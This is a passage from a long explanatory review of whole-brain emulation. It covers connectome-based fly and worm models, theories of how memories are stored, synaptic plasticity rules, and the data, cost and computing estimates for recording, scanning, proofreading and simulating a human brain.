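The virtual fly cannot learn because the program has no plasticity rule to change the connection strengths that the researchers calculated from the map. A neuron's voltage fades within tens of milliseconds unless other neurons keep it active. Finding the banana repeatedly therefore does not make the fly better at finding it. Andregg acknowledged this, and Eon Systems said that its results did not prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour. Philip Shiu, who led the earlier study and now works at Eon, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that he might prefer to call the virtual fly a digital twin or an embodied model.

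A few weeks later, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington showed how little a walking virtual fly proves. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body. They fed signals from the fly's legs into the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained a separate network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements that imitated real flies. The virtual fly walked realistically, even though worms have no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total.

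Brunton and colleagues think a randomly wired network would have worked just as well, because the separate network did all the learning. They did not test this, and reviewers asked them to in the reviews published with *The digital sphinx*. One reviewer also suspected that walking is unusually easy to imitate, since many kinds of circuit produce rhythms, and that the worm's neurons would have performed poorly at visual navigation. Shiu's brain model has already passed a similar test, in which shuffling its connection strengths ruined its predictions. The evidence for the fly's brain model is therefore much stronger than the evidence from the video of its body.

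The missing nerve cord is no longer an obstacle. On 3 September 2026 the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) announced a single map covering a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Modellers can now trace pathways from the brain through the cord to the motor neurons instead of choosing a few commands by hand. Sarah Pugliese and colleagues had already used an earlier map of the cord to find a circuit that can produce a walking rhythm. In October, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) extended this work to the brain and cord together. Untrained models are more informative because no trained controller could be supplying the behaviour.

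Computing power does not limit these models either. Nine days after the announcement, a hobbyist described in *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) how to run all 166,700 neurons on a home computer, with a webcam for eyes and a small walking machine for legs. Simulating 20 milliseconds of the fly's activity took about 14 milliseconds on a graphics card. But the hobbyist had to take the neuron settings from Shiu's model, because the new map does not contain them.

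### A few recordings can go a long way

In 2025 Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar worked out when a connectome is enough to predict a network's activity. They started with an artificial network, the teacher, whose activity they knew completely. A second network, the student, had exactly the same connections and strengths, but had to learn the settings of its neurons. In simplified form, the activity xᵢ of neuron i changes according to

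τ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ φ(gⱼxⱼ + bⱼ) + input.

Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and φ turns a neuron's internal activity into its output. The gain gⱼ sets how sharply neuron j responds, and the bias bⱼ shifts the level at which it becomes active. In the student, every J is known, but the values of g and b are not. With 1,000 neurons, that leaves 2,000 unknown numbers. Without the connectome, there would be up to a million more.

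When Beiran and Litwin-Kumar trained the student only to produce the teacher's output, it often did so with quite different activity, even though it had the teacher's connectome. They then trained it to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons as well. Once they included enough of them, the student's other neurons also began to behave like the teacher's, although it had not been trained on their activity. A student that had to learn its own connections could match the neurons it was trained on and still get the rest wrong.

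The number of neurons researchers have to record depends mainly on how varied the network's activity is, not on how many neurons it has. If thousands of neurons rise and fall in a few shared patterns, a few dozen recordings might be enough. The theory can also help researchers choose the most useful neurons to record. The same effect appeared in the fly's visual system, where one measurement of T4c determined its neighbours' activity.

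In its basic form, the theory assumes that the student has the exact strength of every connection and the right type of equation for every neuron. A modeller of a real brain would know less. A microscope shows the size and number of synapses, which are only a guide to strength, and an equation without neuropeptides has the wrong form for a cell like Usnea. Passive recordings may also fail to show whether two neurons are active together because one drives the other or because a third drives both. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want more experiments that switch particular neurons on and off. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* suggests that this could be manageable in a fly, since its analysis of the wiring found many small groups of neurons that have little effect on cells outside the group. Researchers might be able to test such groups one at a time.

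### A cubic millimetre of mouse

The largest attempt to measure wiring and activity in the same mammal is MICrONS, a project funded by the United States government that published its main results in April 2025. Researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse while it watched videos. They then sliced and scanned roughly a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, which contained some 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses.

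Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used the data to look for a rule that links wiring to function. They found that neurons are more likely to connect if they respond to similar features in an image, even after accounting for how close their fibres run to each other. The rule held within and between layers of the cortex, and between neighbouring visual areas. But it is a statistical tendency, and is not enough to predict what a given neuron will do when the mouse sees a given picture.

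Eric Wang and colleagues trained a large artificial network on recordings from several mice, then adapted it to new mice with much less data. It predicted how individual neurons would respond to new videos and to kinds of images that were not in its training data. It could also help predict a neuron's anatomical type from its responses. But the network did not use the wiring map to predict activity, so in the terms used here it is a very good simulation of part of the visual cortex, not an emulation.

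The mouse results mostly concern what activity reveals about anatomy, but emulation requires predicting activity from anatomy. The map was not yet suited to that harder task, because many of the inputs to a cubic millimetre of cortex come from outside it, and people had checked and corrected the full shapes of only a small share of the neurons. The results don't show that mammalian wiring is enough to predict activity, but they also give little reason to think it could never be enough.

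### Missing data or a missing principle?

A brain's activity can't be worked out from its wiring alone, even in a worm. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, calls a simulation built from a wiring diagram "a twin of the wiring", because its builders have to assume how the neurons behave and keep the brain in a single state. When researchers have been able to find out why a model failed, the cause has usually been an unknown synapse strength, a neuron that the model wrongly treated as inactive at rest, or a chemical signal that the images did not show. Models also tend to improve when researchers add the missing measurements. So far, the problem looks much more like a shortage of data than a missing principle of how brains work.

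Researchers lack more than data. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* pointed out that they generally do not know which biological quantities to measure, or how precisely. They may also have to discover new signals first, as with oxytocin in the milk reflex. That work is science, even if each discovery turns out to be as unremarkable as Usnea's peptide.

A preserved and sliced brain can provide no recordings, so anyone hoping to upload a particular person from one would have to read each neuron's settings from its shape and chemistry, or borrow them from similar neurons in other brains. The fly models show that borrowing can work when neurons fall into well-defined types. When Lappalainen's team merged all the excitatory types into one, and did the same with the inhibitory types, the predictions became about as poor as with random settings. But the lobster simulations suggest that even neurons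 of the same type may have different settings in different animals.

A stricter version of the test proposed for brain organoids could distinguish between these possibilities in worms or flies. Researchers would build the best model they could from a large group of animals and then stop adjusting it. Using only a scan of a new animal's brain, they would predict how its neurons respond when each one is activated in turn. To be useful, the predictions would have to be more accurate than both those made from a shuffled connectome and the average responses of the other animals. At best, they could be expected to match how accurately the animal's own responses predict the results of a repeat experiment.

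If the model came close to that limit without recordings from the new animal, scanning would be enough for the responses tested in that species. If it came close only after the modellers saw some of those recordings, the necessary rules would be known, but the scan would be missing something about the individual. If it stayed far below the limit however many recordings and molecular measurements the researchers added, that would be the strongest sign yet that the rules are wrong.

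## Is it known how brains store memories?

A copy of a person's brain without the person's memories would fail as an upload, even if its neurons fired realistically. People often confuse three questions about memory: where the brain stores a memory, whether anyone could read it from a preserved brain, and what rule lets a living brain form new ones. Answering one does not necessarily answer the others. Henry Molaison, an American whose surgeon removed much of his hippocampus in 1953, kept many of his older memories but could form almost no new memories of events. An upload that kept a person's memories but had no working rule for learning might be in a similar state.

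Surgery provides good evidence that long-term memories do not depend on ongoing electrical activity. To repair the arch of the aorta, surgeons sometimes cool a patient, often to about 18 °C, until electrodes on the scalp detect no brain activity, and then stop the patient's circulation for roughly half an hour. Patients generally wake with their old memories, although some suffer strokes or lasting cognitive problems. If those memories existed only as patterns of electrical activity, they should have been lost when the activity stopped. But scalp electrodes could miss faint activity deep in the brain. The operation also does not show whether synapses, proteins or DNA hold the memories, because cooling leaves all of them in place, or whether memories would survive the chemicals used to preserve a brain for scanning.

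### Strengthened synapses

The standard view is that the brain stores memories in the pattern and strengths of the connections between neurons. Most of the neuroscientists in a 2025 survey favoured this view. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a connection grows stronger when one neuron repeatedly helps another to fire. In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported that a burst of rapid stimulation made synapses in the hippocampus more effective for hours, an effect now known as long-term potentiation (LTP).

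The best-studied form of long-term potentiation (LTP) depends on NMDA receptors, which open only if a neurotransmitter arrives while the receiving cell is active. Calcium then flows in and starts the reactions that strengthen that synapse. Other synapses on the same cell can stay as they were, so a single neuron could take part in many memories.

*Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) reviews four tests that other researchers had proposed for the theory that synaptic plasticity is the mechanism of long-term memory storage.

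| Test | What the theory predicts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Learning changes synapses | Found after many kinds of learning |
| Prevention | Blocking the change prevents learning | The largest body of evidence, but the drugs and mutations often have other effects |
| Erasure | Undoing the change removes the memory | Found for some fear memories and motor skills |
| Mimicry | Making the same changes in an untrained animal creates the memory | Very little |

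In one experiment, researchers paired shocks with light that activated a pathway carrying sound signals to the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. The animals learned to fear the stimulation. A pattern of light that weakened that pathway's synapses removed the fear, and a pattern that strengthened them brought it back.

In *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity*, the Harvard neuroscientist Gershman (2022) objects that such experiments cannot distinguish storing a memory from expressing it. If the memory were inside the cells but needed strong synapses to affect behaviour, weakening the synapses would hide it without erasing it. He also notes that drugs blocking NMDA receptors stop rats from learning to find a hidden platform in a pool, but not if the rats have had some earlier training.

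Synapses also seem too short-lived to hold a memory for decades. Many sit on spines, small bumps on a dendrite, and a typical spine in one part of the mouse hippocampus lasts only a week or two. Defenders of the view that synapses store memories reply that some spines in the cortex last for months, that LTP has lasted at least a year in living animals, and that a network can change individual synapses while preserving its overall response. This turnover matters less for emulation than it seems to, because a scan has to capture only the pattern that holds the memory at that moment, even if different synapses held it a year earlier.

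### Cells that bring back a memory

Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram. *How Does the Sparse Memory “Engram” Neurons Encode the Memory* explains how researchers tag the cells involved. They use mice with an added gene that neural activity can switch on, and they give the mice the drug doxycycline to keep it off. They withdraw the drug shortly before giving a mouse a mild shock in a distinctive box. Neurons active during the experience then make a light-sensitive channel, so researchers can later make them fire with blue light.

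Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues did this in 2012 with cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. The light made mice freeze in a box where nothing bad had happened to them. Silencing tagged cells during recall reduced fear, according to the review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*. Ramirez and Liu later tagged the cells active in a harmless box and reactivated them while shocking the mice somewhere else. The mice then feared the harmless box.

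Activating tagged cells with light can also recover memories that an animal seems to have lost. Mice normally forget what they learned in infancy. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, researchers tagged cells in mice that received shocks at 17 days old, and light still made the mice freeze at 63 days. Mice that had received no shocks did not freeze. These experiments identify cells that can trigger a memory, but not which property of those cells holds the information. *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* warns that light can also change the activity of neighbouring untagged cells.

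Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues looked for that information in 2015. They trained mice to fear a box and immediately injected them with a drug that stops cells from making the new proteins that lasting LTP requires. The next day the mice showed little fear of the box. Their tagged cells in the dentate gyrus had no more spines than untagged cells, and the synapses bringing signals into them were no stronger. Yet when the researchers activated the tagged cells with light, the mice froze as much as mice that had not received the drug.

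After the drug was given, tagged cells in the dentate gyrus were still more likely to connect with tagged cells in CA3, the next region along the pathway, than with untagged ones. Ryan and Tonegawa's group therefore suggested that the pattern of connections stores the memory and that stronger synapses make it easier to retrieve. Abraham and colleagues caution that stronger synapses elsewhere in the circuit might have survived, and that the drug may not have blocked all protein production.

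WPI-IIIS's *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (August 2026) supports the same conclusion. It reports that memories kept through artificial hibernation depended on the spatial arrangement of synapses, not on the strength of each one. This is encouraging for copying memories from a scan, because synapse strength is harder to measure than arrangement.

### How could a synapse store a number?

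The cognitive scientist Gallistel (2021), in *The physical basis of memory*, thinks neuroscientists are looking for memories in the wrong place. Knowing that two people are associated in someone's mind doesn't reveal facts about them, such as whether they were married or owned a carwash together. Animals remember facts, many of them numerical, such as distances, durations and directions, and use them in calculations that nobody could have foreseen when the memory formed. A theory of memory should therefore specify a code, meaning a rule for storing facts in a physical structure so that the brain can recover them. In an essay for Nautilus, Gallistel recalls that roomfuls of neuroscientists were stumped or would not answer when asked how changed synapses could store a number.

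Gallistel's main example is a desert ant, which wanders in search of food and then heads straight home. To do this, it must keep a running total of how far it has gone in each direction. He assumes paces of a millimetre, so a journey of a kilometre takes a million paces. If the ant updates two numbers at each pace, one for each axis of a map, its brain has to produce two million values in about an hour.

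Gallistel suggests that molecules such as RNA could store these numbers. RNA is a chain of units of four kinds, so a chain of 11 units can take 4¹¹, or about four million, different forms. Adding a unit uses one molecule of ATP, the cell's energy supply, whereas sending a single spike to another cell can use about 100 million. But on Gallistel's figures, the ant takes a million paces an hour, or about 280 a second, while cells add only 10 to 100 units to a chain each second. Writing one chain would therefore take at least a tenth of a second, or about 30 paces. The ant would need to build many chains at once or update the numbers less often. Nobody has found machinery in a neuron that writes numbers this way or reads them back.

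Artificial networks partly answer his challenge. A language model can give the year a war began, although nobody wrote the date into any of its weights. Connection strengths can therefore hold numbers without an obvious code. But language models usually need many examples to learn a fact, while an ant can remember where it found food after one visit, so their success does not show that brains use the same method.

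### A cell that learns when to pause

The best experimental evidence for Gallistel's view comes from the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps time movements. If a signal regularly comes a fraction of a second before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to blink just before the puff. Large neurons called Purkinje cells control the timing. They normally fire dozens of times a second, and a well-timed pause in their firing produces the blink.

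In the usual explanation, the signal sets off activity in other cells at many different delays. The Purkinje cell weakens its synapses with the cells that fire just before the puff and so learns when to pause. Fredrik Johansson and colleagues removed that source of timing in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (2014). In ferrets whose forebrains they had disconnected, they sent identical pulses every 10 milliseconds along the fibres that lead directly to a Purkinje cell. After an interval of 200 to 800 milliseconds, they stimulated the fibre that normally signals the puff. The cells still learned to pause at the right time, even when a drug blocked the inhibitory cells around them.

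Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues later examined such recordings trial by trial in *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* (2022). The pause was usually a single long gap between spikes, and its start and end times were proportional to the interval the cell had learned. One volley of input was enough to trigger it. The cell therefore seems to hold a record of the duration, which uniform changes in the strength of its inputs could not provide.

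This is strong evidence that at least one kind of memory involves more than synaptic strength, but weaker evidence for a molecular code that could store any fact. In *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses*, Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues (2021) modelled how chemistry inside the Purkinje cell's synapses could store the interval. The memory would then still be at the synapse, but in a form other than strength. Researchers also still consider explanations based on networks. *Cerebellar Time and Relative Time*, a 2026 review, includes them alongside learning in the Purkinje cell.

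### Memories in molecules

Advocates of molecular storage also point to memories that survive the loss of synapses. Fruit flies trained as larvae to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although metamorphosis takes apart many of the connections involved. Some experiments suggest that flatworms keep a learned response after losing their heads and growing new ones, but these results remain controversial.

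In 2018 David Glanzman's laboratory extracted RNA from sea slugs that had received electric shocks and injected it into slugs that had not. A day later the recipients kept their siphons withdrawn for longer after being touched, as shocked slugs do. The effect disappeared if the researchers blocked DNA methylation, the attachment of chemical tags that help control which genes are active. The RNA also made sensory neurons more excitable, so it may have transferred a general sensitivity rather than a record of any particular event.

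The main difficulty with the idea that memories are stored in the cell's nucleus is that learning can strengthen a few of a neuron's thousands of synapses and leave the rest unchanged. Abraham and colleagues ask how tags on the neuron's DNA could specify which synapses. In *The Synaptic Theory of Memory*, Langille and Brown (2018) accept that learning sets off a chain of chemical events inside the cell, but argue that the resulting memories belong to networks that depend on modified synapses.

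Gershman tries to combine the two views. In his theory, molecules inside neurons store the brain's model of how the world works, and synapses store a fast method for guessing what is happening now. The molecules might record that dogs bark, for instance, while the synapses let the brain go straight from a bark to the idea of a dog. He connects them through the equation

log p(x) = D − F.

Here p(x) is the overall probability of the sensory input, D measures how far the brain's conclusions are from the ideal ones, and F is the free energy, which can be estimated without knowing the ideal conclusions. Changing the synapses or the molecules does not affect p(x), so any change that lowers F must lower D by the same amount. Both kinds of learning would therefore serve the same goal of lowering F. The theory explains why damage to synapses disrupts recall even if the facts are stored elsewhere,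 but Gershman calls it "just a sketch", and nobody has worked out what a pattern of molecular tags would represent.

Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, conclude that memory storage in synaptic strengths alone "remains unproven" and that the theory of molecular storage still lacks a well-tested mechanism. They also doubt that there is only one storage method, since evolution could have produced different ones in different species, or even within one brain.

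If Gallistel or Gershman is right, emulation would be much harder. Its builders would have to measure molecules inside each neuron, which is more detail than most participants in the 2007 Oxford workshop expected to need. The builders would also need rules for how the molecules change and how they affect firing. Those rules do not exist, so emulation would require new science as well as better measurement.

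### Reading a preserved brain

Nobody is known to have decoded a specific learned memory from a static map of a brain. An emulation could contain a memory that no one had decoded, but decoding one from a scan would show that the scan had captured what the memory depends on.

The closest attempts have started with cells already known to be involved. Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, tagged neurons that were active while mice learned, and later used an electron microscope to reconstruct those neurons. Tagged cells in CA3 were not much more likely to connect with tagged cells in CA1, the next region, than with untagged ones. Their output fibres did have more of the unusual swellings that form synapses with several dendrites at once. Ryan's team had found preferential connections at an earlier step in the pathway, so the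 two results do not directly conflict. But someone searching an unlabelled map could not find this engram just by looking for cells with unusually many connections to each other.

Carboncopies Foundation's *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025), a journal club on the study of the same name held with the group Aspirational Neuroscience, presented a "Memory Decoding Challenge" in which a team would have to work out a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses. In a simple blind test, researchers could toss a coin for each of ten animals to decide which of two smells it learns to avoid, then give the decoders only the scans. Guessing would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. A harder version would use a route or sequence that the decoders had never seen in a labelled scan, so they could not succeed just by recognising a familiar change.

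Fruit flies are a good place to start because evidence already places many of their memories of smells at the synapses between two kinds of neuron in a structure called the mushroom body. It is less clear what lasting change an image of those synapses would show. Zanichelli and colleagues note that electron microscopy captures little about the receptors and other molecules that affect a synapse's strength. If researchers failed to decode memories from electron microscope images but succeeded once they had a map of particular proteins, they would learn which measurements an upload needs.

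### Rules for new memories

The best-known rule for how a synapse changes depends on the order in which its two neurons fire. In its simplest form, if the sending neuron fires a time t before the receiving neuron, the synapse strengthens by A e^(−t/τ), and if it fires afterwards, the synapse weakens by a similar amount. With a typical τ of 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds produces about 61% of the maximum effect and a gap of 100 milliseconds less than 1%. Experiments found almost no change when the gap was longer than about 40 to 60 milliseconds.

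Animals often have to connect events much further apart in time. In 2017 Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues described a different rule, behavioural-timescale plasticity, in CA1 neurons of mice running on a treadmill. A long burst of electrical activity in a cell's dendrites, called a plateau potential, strengthened inputs that had been active within several seconds before or after it. A single plateau could be enough to make the cell fire at that place on later laps. A mouse running at 25 centimetres a second covers little more than a centimetre in a 50-millisecond window, but half a metre in two seconds.

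Recent work has made behavioural-timescale plasticity look both more important and more complicated. In 2024 Anant Jain, Ryohei Yasuda and colleagues induced it at a single spine and found that CaMKII, an enzyme long linked to long-term potentiation, became active in the dendrite 10 to 100 seconds after the triggering events. Blocking the enzyme during that delay prevented the synapse from strengthening. In 2025 Antoine Madar, Mark Sheffield and colleagues tested this rule and the spike-timing rule against recordings from mice exploring familiar and new places. Behavioural-timescale plasticity better explained how the locations where place cells fired shifted from lap to lap. It also worked somewhat differently in the hippocampal regions CA3 and CA1.

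Even a single neuron can follow more than one rule for changing its synapses. William Wright, Takaki Komiyama and colleagues watched individual synapses in the motor cortex while mice learned a movement. They reported in 2025 that synapses on a cell's upper dendrites strengthened when they were active at the same time as neighbouring synapses, while those on its lower dendrites strengthened when they were active as the cell fired. Stopping the cell from firing reduced the changes only on the lower dendrites.

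None of these rules explains how an animal learns to avoid a food that made it sick hours later. Gershman adds that animals often learn at the same rate when the delay between two events and the time between trials increase in proportion, a pattern that LTP does not generally show. Slower chemical processes may explain part of this. A change at a weakly stimulated synapse can last if the synapse captures proteins that the cell made in response to strong stimulation elsewhere, even when the two stimulations are hours apart. An emulation that based learning only on spike timing would miss this interaction, and it could recall old memories well but learn incorrectly from new experiences.

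## What would still have to be built to emulate a human brain?

Neuroscientists do not yet know all the rules by which brains form memories, or whether a copy would need measurements of molecules as well as synapses. Suppose they settled both questions and found that a copy needs only the right wiring, the right settings for each neuron and synapse, and the rule for how those settings change. Someone would still have to record brains at work, preserve and scan one, trace its neurons, fit a model to the results, run the model and give it a body. Each of these steps already works on a small scale.

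### Recording

Recordings of neural activity supply the parameters that a wiring map leaves out, and researchers can use them to check whether a finished model behaves like the original brain. Nobody has recorded single spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best coverage so far is about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, but the methods that record from so many cells are usually too slow to separate one spike from the next.

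The largest recordings in mice follow about a million neurons, a little over 1% of the brain, at two images a second. The mice carry an added gene for a protein that glows when a cell is active. Tissue scatters light, so microscopes cannot pick out single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres below the surface. Researchers cannot use this method in people, partly for ethical reasons. Surgeons can instead insert a thin silicon probe during a brain operation. One study recorded up to about 100 neurons at a time this way, typically for 10 to 20 minutes.

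Schons assumes that a good recording needs 200 measurements per neuron each second. For 86 billion neurons, that makes 17.2 trillion measurements a second, more than 8 million times the rate of the largest mouse recordings, which make 2 million. Recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. At that pace, closing the gap would take roughly another sixty years, but Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever close it, because every known method gives up either coverage or detail.

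### Preserving and scanning

Preservation is much further along. Technicians pump chemicals through the blood vessels to fix the brain's proteins in place. In 2018 the company 21st Century Medicine won a prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation for preserving a whole pig brain. The brain's fine structure looked intact under an electron microscope, although the judges could examine only samples of it.

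To map the wiring, researchers cut the tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. The fastest machines use 91 beams at once and, allowing for downtime, each capture 100 to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second. A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels that are 10 nanometres wide, so one machine takes two to four months to scan it.

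A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that scanning one within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. They put the set-up cost of an advanced instrument at $0.5 million to $10 million, which implies $15 billion to $300 billion for the microscopes alone. X-ray imaging is much faster. SYNAPSE, a group of laboratories that uses particle accelerators to produce the X-rays, has reached a cubic millimetre a minute, fast enough to scan a human brain in a little over two years. But its target resolution of 300 nanometres is too coarse to show individual synapses.

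### How much data would a scan produce?

The largest piece of human brain that anyone has scanned finely enough to show synapses came from the temporal cortex of a patient who had surgery for epilepsy. It measured 1.05 cubic millimetres and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, or 1.4 million gigabytes. Scaled up to a whole brain, that gives

1.4 petabytes ÷ 1.05 × 1,200,000 = 1.6 million petabytes, or 1.6 zettabytes.

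Zanichelli and colleagues reach a similar answer, 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, by counting 10-nanometre voxels at two bytes each. They also cite an estimate of about 16 zettabytes for the world's digital storage in 2025, so the images of one brain would fill around a tenth of it. Several choices could change the result by a factor of ten or more.

| Choice | Effect on the data | Total for one brain |
|---|---|---|
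| Make voxels 2.5 times as wide in each direction | 16 times less | About 100 exabytes (0.1 zettabytes) |
| Compress the images as far as tracing software has tolerated in tests | 128 times less | About 12.5 exabytes |
| Image 30 colours, to label different molecules | 30 times more | About 48 zettabytes |
| Keep only a list of connections | About 1.6 million times less | About 1 petabyte |

The last figure assumes 100 trillion synapses and about 10 bytes to identify the two neurons at each one. A list of only the connections in a whole brain would therefore need less storage than the images of that one cubic millimetre. Discarding the images would be reckless today, because nobody knows which details an emulation needs, but it would be reasonable once the scientific questions were settled.

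Scaling up from the sample by tissue volume gives a good estimate of the amount of image data for a whole brain, but it underestimates the number of neurons. The sample contained about 16,000 neurons, which scales up to 18 billion for the whole brain. The actual number is about 86 billion, because about 69 billion neurons are densely packed into the cerebellum.

### Tracing and proofreading

Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and even rare mistakes accumulate over a long fibre. At 20 nanometres per slice, a fibre 10 centimetres long passes through 5 million images. If the software lost the fibre once in every million images, it would follow the whole length correctly less than 1% of the time. People therefore have to check its work, rejoining pieces it wrongly split and separating pieces it wrongly merged. They had finished only 104 neurons in the human sample when Zanichelli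 and colleagues wrote.

The total cost of reconstructing a neuron has still fallen a long way, from about $16,500 for the first roundworm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At the lower price, a human brain would cost

86 billion neurons × $100 = $8.6 trillion.

This figure is even less certain than the one for data. Zebrafish larvae have tiny neurons, and Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 for a rodent neuron. At that price, proofreading a human brain would cost $86 trillion, most of the world's annual economic output. But the average human neuron might be much cheaper to map than a large cell in the cortex, because most cerebellar neurons are small and have only a few inputs. To map a human brain for a billion dollars, researchers would have to cut the cost to about one cent per neuron.

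Automation could make the largest difference. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would take up to 17 years. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five of those years and produce 500 petabytes of images. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading, in which people check the software's work, would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, more than 95% of the combined cost.

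Google Research has since developed PATHFINDER, a program that proposes many ways of joining the fragments of a neuron and uses a second network to identify which shapes look biologically plausible. It sped up proofreading 84-fold, to about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. At that rate, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours. If proofreaders earned $10 an hour, this would cost about $75 million, around a hundredth of Wellcome's lower figure. A human brain would take 18 billion hours and cost about $180 billion. These estimates assume that the program works as well on other tissue as on the high-quality images used to test it.

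### Swollen tissue and barcodes

Expansion microscopy could replace electron microscopy. Researchers soak brain tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue's molecules apart evenly. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate objects less than about 250 nanometres apart, but it can resolve details of about 20 nanometres in tissue that has grown sixteenfold in each direction. The method also lets researchers stain particular proteins, which could help them work out a synapse's strength or find gap junctions.

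In 2025 a team used this approach to trace neurons in about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, which took 6.5 hours to image on a standard microscope. The same microscope would need about 370 years for a whole mouse brain, so the method depends on faster optics, which other teams are building. A human brain expanded twentyfold in each direction would fill nearly 10,000 litres, and nobody has tried to expand tissue evenly on anything near that scale.

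Labelling neurons with protein barcodes would make the tracing easier. The non-profit E11 Bio uses viruses to carry genes for 18 proteins into neurons, and each neuron makes its own combination, which serves as its barcode. In principle, 18 proteins that are either present or absent allow 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, combinations. If a slice is damaged, software can look for the same combination on the other side of the gap. In a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as a single colour did.

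A human brain would need more proteins. Using 25 of them would give about 34 million combinations, or barcodes, so some 2,400 neurons would share each one. Their positions could distinguish most of these neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that only about 10 million neurons would share both a barcode and a synapse. Delivery is a harder problem, because the virus they cite as an example reaches only 5% to 20% of brain cells when injected into the blood. Neurons must also be alive to make the proteins, so this method cannot be used on brains that are already preserved. A person who wanted to use it would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death.

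Schons thinks researchers could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million by combining expansion, barcodes and PATHFINDER, although elsewhere in the same essay he puts the cost of the first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions. He multiplies the $100 million by a thousand to get about $100 billion for the first human map. No one has yet combined the three methods on a whole mammalian brain.

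### Fitting the model

A modeller fits a model neuron by adjusting its settings until it responds as the real cell does. Software can now do much of this automatically, the way AI developers train a network. Schons estimates that a fairly simple model neuron has between 100 and 10,000 settings. At the higher figure, a model of a human brain would have 860 trillion settings, several hundred times as many as the leading AI models of late 2025. Zanichelli and colleagues give no general estimate of how much computing is needed, because it varies so much with the model and the data.

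Suitable data are harder to get than computers. The most useful datasets cover both the wiring and the activity of one animal's brain, but they are rare. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one young zebrafish and then scanned its brain. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and proofreaders were still correcting the wiring map when Schons described it in 2026.

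### Running it

Computers can already simulate as many neurons as a human brain has. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu et al., 2026) describes the largest such run, on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Model of each neuron | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum, K computer, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Single point | 578 times slower than life |
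| Human brain, Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Single point | 65 to 119 times slower |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku, 2025 | Nearly 10 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | 32 times slower |
| Human brain, LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Single point | Not reported |

Brain simulation has progressed quickly. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports that an earlier simulator modelled 1.6 billion neurons of a cat's visual cortex. It would have needed about 43 minutes to simulate one second of activity if its neurons had averaged four spikes a second.

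The main limit is now moving data rather than processor speed. When a neuron spikes, the computer has to add a small number to each of the thousands of neurons it connects to. The arithmetic is trivial, but the numbers are scattered across memory, often on other machines, and the processors spend much of their time waiting for them. On LineShine, the average message between processes was only 357 bytes, while network links usually need several thousand bytes at a time to reach full speed. Feng and colleagues grouped the messages and sent some early, using the natural delay before a spike reaches its target. Even so, the simulation ran at 24.4 quadrillion operations a second, about 1% of the theoretical peak of the machines it used.

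This imbalance has been growing for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processor speed has tripled, while memory speed has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of links between chips by a factor of 1.4. Over twenty years, these rates multiply processor speed by about 59,000, memory speed by 110 and link speed by 29.

Feng and colleagues also avoided storing synapses. Their model chooses connections at random and never changes them, so the computer can regenerate them each time a neuron fires. In a test on a small part of the brain, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to about a fifth. An emulation could not use this method, because its connections would come from a scan and would change as it learned.

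Schons estimates that a human-scale model with the simplest neurons would need about 20,000 modern graphics processors and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, and would still run slowly because of the time spent moving data. Clusters of 100,000 such processors already exist for training AI, so the hardware for a simple, slow model is close. More detailed neurons would need more hardware, and the estimate leaves out long-term learning, neuromodulators and glia.

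### What the neuron count leaves out

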